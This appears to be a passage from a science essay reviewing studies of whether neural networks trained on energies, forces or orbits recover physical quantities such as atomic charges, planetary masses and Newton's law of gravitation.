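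*Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces* (Kim, King and colleagues, 2024) first tests the method on a simulated gas of 128 atoms, half with the charge of a proton and half with the opposite charge. After training on only ten snapshots, the network's hidden numbers matched the true charges almost exactly once the researchers had corrected the overall sign, which is arbitrary because the energy contains only products of two charges. Models without the long-range term made errors more than ten times as large.

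The second test was potassium fluoride in water. The reference forces came from a standard simplified model that puts a charge of −0.8476 on each oxygen atom, +0.4238 on each hydrogen atom, +1 on each potassium ion and −1 on each fluoride ion. The network recovered these values after a couple of hundred snapshots. Water screens most of an ion's charge at a distance, but the network was given the force on every atom.

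In both tests, the reference energies followed Coulomb's law with one fixed charge per atom, the same form built into the model. The results show that energies and forces can determine the charges when the model is given the right form in advance.

### Molecules without true atomic charges

The electrons in a real molecule form a continuous cloud, and chemists use several methods to divide it among the atoms. These methods give different atomic charges, so there is no true set for a learning system to recover. The multipole moments of the whole molecule don't depend on the method.

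Kim and colleagues trained a model on ten arrangements of a positive and a negative molecular ion, 0.5 to 1.2 nm apart, and tested it at 1.2 to 1.5 nm. The model's hidden numbers added up to +1.09 for one ion and −0.83 for the other. The true charges, which were not in the training data, are +1 and −1. At large separations, though, the force between two ions depends mainly on the product of their charges, so it doesn't determine each charge separately.

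A harder test used polar dipeptides, molecules made of two linked amino acids. The researchers trained on energies and forces, used the hidden numbers to calculate the dipole and quadrupole moments of unseen dipeptides, and compared them with the moments from DFT. R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, was 0.993 for the dipole and 0.954 for the quadrupole. Charges calculated from the electron cloud by a standard method gave 0.960 for the quadrupole.

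The network's atomic charges correlate with the standard ones, and in both sets oxygen is the most negative element, followed by nitrogen, carbon and hydrogen. But the charges on individual atoms differ considerably. The two sets can still have the same low moments, because a molecule of 40 atoms has 40 atomic charges, and its total charge, dipole and quadrupole fix only nine combinations of them. The difference between the sets can be close to a silent source. In this test, a network trained on forces and a recipe applied to electron clouds gave matching values for the quantities a distant observer can measure, but divided them among the atoms differently.

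A similar pattern appeared in a solid. A pair of gold atoms on magnesium oxide can stand upright or lie flat, and aluminium atoms more than 1 nm below the surface affect which position has the lower energy. In DFT, the flat position is 935 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) higher in energy than the upright one without aluminium, and 67 meV lower with it. The network with hidden charges gave 931 meV higher and 71 meV lower. Its short-range counterpart gave 431 meV higher in both cases, because atoms that far down are outside its range.

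The network's charges in the oxide were much smaller than those from another standard method, and they were mainly on the gold and the aluminium. The two sets of charges were much closer in how they changed when aluminium was present. Kim and colleagues suggest that the short-range part can account for the alternating charges of an undisturbed crystal, so the hidden numbers only have to describe the differences that matter at a distance.

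### How much does Coulomb's law contribute?

A later survey by Kim and Cheng (2025), *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought*, makes Coulomb's law with one charge per atom its first design principle. Its second is to avoid training on the charges that chemists assign. Kim and Cheng both helped develop the method, and their university has filed a provisional patent on it.

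They tested whether one number per atom is enough by letting each atom in liquid water have several. Accuracy improved only slightly, and not consistently. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether the summary is short. But the extra numbers also had to act through Coulomb sums, so the test does not show how many numbers a network would use if it could choose the form of the interaction.

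Kim and Cheng also report that five different short-range models, each with the same charge calculation added, recover Born effective charges. An atom's Born effective charge is the change in the dipole moment per unit distance that the atom moves, and DFT can compute it without a rule for dividing electrons among atoms. In water, electrons respond quickly and weaken the force between distant charges by a factor of 1.78, so a network that learns from forces finds charges that are too small by a factor of 1.33, the square root of 1.78. Multiplying the hidden numbers by 1.33 corrects for this. The five models describe an atom's surroundings in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence of convergence, although all five share the built-in law.

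Other successful methods leave out Coulomb's law. One of them, Ewald message passing, lets the network learn how strongly waves of each length should carry information between atoms. The resulting features have many dimensions and cannot be read directly as charges. Kim and Cheng say it is hard to tell which strategy will be more accurate. Their own method and LOREM, a model of the freer kind, are both among the most accurate on a set of standard tests, but the comparisons use different short-range models. Accurate prediction therefore does not require a separate variable for charge.

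### What energies and forces leave open

Ibrahim (2026), in *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials*, analysed which properties of the hidden charges the training data determine. Reversing the sign of every charge changes nothing. Moving charge between neighbouring atoms mostly changes the short-range energy, which the rest of the model can compensate for. Multiplying all the charges by the same factor would change the force between well-separated groups of atoms, but typical training boxes are only about a nanometre wide, so the data constrain this factor weakly.

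The net charge can also be wrong. Ibrahim trained three models on clusters of table salt, one with nine sodium and eight chlorine atoms and one with a sodium atom removed. Both clusters have a true charge of +1, because the sodium leaves as a neutral atom. The models gave these results:

| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Total charge, nine sodium atoms | Total charge, eight sodium atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
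| Short-range only | 1.44 | none | none |
| Hidden charges, total left free | 0.58 | about +0.2 | about −0.8 |
| Hidden charges, total set to +1 | 0.42 | +1 | +1 |

In the model with a free total, each atom's charge depends only on its surroundings, so removing a sodium atom also removes its charge of about one unit. The total is wrong by up to 1.8 proton charges, yet the energies are nearly as good, probably because each training example is a single cluster in empty space, with no distant charge that would respond to the total. The third model gets the total right because Ibrahim supplies it and spreads any surplus evenly over the atoms.

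Kim and colleagues had reported that the hidden charges usually add up to roughly the right total without any constraint. Ibrahim used a separately written version of the method, with different descriptions of the atoms and a different training procedure, which may account for part of the disagreement. Even so, this kind of learning system can fail to find the total charge, which a distant observer can measure exactly using Gauss's law.

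Ibrahim also compared the charges that the free and constrained models had learned separately. In liquid water, the two models' atomic charges had a correlation of 1.00 and differed by a factor of about 1.2. In a collection of ices and other forms of water, the correlation was −0.98, negative because one model's charges had the opposite sign. In the salt clusters, the correlation was 0.61 after subtracting each cluster's average charge.

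The agreement in water is less impressive than it looks, because a neutral water molecule with equal charges on its two hydrogens has only one adjustable charge. The oxygen must balance the hydrogens, so two models that both make the molecules nearly neutral can hardly differ except in the sign and scale of the charges. The charges in the salt clusters are less constrained, and there the models diverged.

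The clusters also show that the molecular moments don't always match. Measured from the centre of each cluster, the constrained model's dipole moments were proportional to those from a standard recipe but pointed the opposite way. The free overall sign alone doesn't explain this, because reversing the uneven part of the charges would have changed the long-range energy by far more than the model's error. The short-range part had adapted to the reversed dipole. The success with dipeptides may depend on the kind of molecule in the data.

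The hidden charges lacked another property of real charge, local conservation, because the constrained model conserves only the total. When a water molecule's hidden charge rises, the model spreads the opposite charge over the whole box at once, with no current carrying charge between them. In simulations at 300 K, each molecule's hidden charge fluctuated by about 0.04 proton charges.

This affects screening, because a medium whose molecules can gain and lose charge freely may behave like a conductor. Ibrahim simulated boxes of 512 and 1,728 molecules and estimated that the hidden charges respond as an insulator with a dielectric constant between 19 and 71. The estimate assumes a particular formula for the response at long distances, and the training boxes were too small to constrain that response. Another trained model could behave differently. Ibrahim concludes that only a model with local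 charge conservation built in would be guaranteed to behave as an insulator.

### Masses from thirty years of orbits

For gravity, the corresponding question is whether a network can find the masses of bodies from their motion. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates them from a model of gravity fitted to observations, so the data already obey the law the researchers hoped to recover.

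The network assigns each body one adjustable number that stays the same throughout. For every pair of bodies, it calculates a force from their two numbers and their separation. The program applies Newton's second law by adding up the forces on each body and dividing by the body's number to get its acceleration. It also applies the third law, so the two bodies in each pair exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The designers fixed the Sun's number at 1, but supplied neither the other masses nor the way the force depends on distance.

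The learned numbers matched the true masses with an average error of about 9 per cent. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for short formulas, to fit the network's forces. Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than a hundred million candidates. When they replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6 per cent. The formula then predicted orbits as accurately as Newton's law with the true masses.

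The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons. In Newton's law the force on a body is proportional to its own mass, so its acceleration doesn't depend on that mass. A body's mass can be inferred only from the accelerations of its neighbours, and Mercury and Venus have no moons. Ten training runs from different random starting points gave much the same masses for influential bodies. The network therefore determined the masses that could be inferred from the data and left the others uncertain, as a human astronomer would have to.

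This is stronger evidence than the recovery of charges, because the network had to find the inverse-square law as well. But it was built to use one fixed number per body, and fitting the data would not have led it to use more. Saturn's flattening, for example, changes its pull on the close moon Mimas by only about a quarter of one per cent. The average squared relative error of the network's accelerations was 0.2 per cent, which corresponds to a typical error of four or five per cent, so the effect of a quadrupole moment would have been lost in the error.

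### Good orbits without a law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters and learned to predict the next position from only a sequence of earlier ones, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 steps. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

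To test whether the transformer had also learned mechanics, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. They gave it the true force at one per cent of the points on the planets' orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples.

They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five separate samples. Each sample gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's. Three of the five did not contain the distance.

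Even a learner that understood Newton's laws perfectly would usually be unable to do part of this task, which was to predict the exact strength of the force. That requires the planet's mass, which usually can't be worked out from these data because the simulations left out the forces between planets, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit round a much heavier star.

But that doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. The masses then cancel, so the correct answer depends only on how the distance changes along the orbit.

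Vafa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. In such pairs, the ratio of the bodies' distances from their common centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the period and size of the orbit give the sum. The transformer still did badly, and its formula made the force fall exponentially with distance. At least for this network and training method, learning to predict the next position accurately was not enough to produce a usable version of mass or force.

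### Two memories, two summaries

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the rounding of positions. Rounding turns each coordinate into one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network starts with no information that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places. The researchers could recover coordinates from the trained transformer's representation of the symbols with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. The network needs accurate distances to calculate a force that depends on distance.

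In their own experiments, they gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use. To see what it was calculating, they checked how well a linear formula could recover various physical quantities from its internal activity. The results were:

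| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Liu and colleagues call it Keplerian, after Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, and they call the other one Newtonian. They speculate that only the Newtonian kind would work in situations unlike its training data.

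The short memory nearly dictates the result. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, a time Δt apart, the next one is roughly

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + (acceleration) Δt²

The first two terms come straight from the input, so only the acceleration, the force per unit mass, is left to calculate. The network with 100 positions has no such restriction, and the quantities it represents best are those that stay constant along an orbit. *The Telephone Theorem* identifies the same kind of quantities when information passes through many steps.

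The two networks summarise the same orbits differently, but one could translate between the summaries if the star's mass is known. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction of travel, determines its velocity. Neither network had to find a mass. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so their experiment can't show whether a transformer would learn a star's mass, the number that its planets' orbits reveal most clearly.
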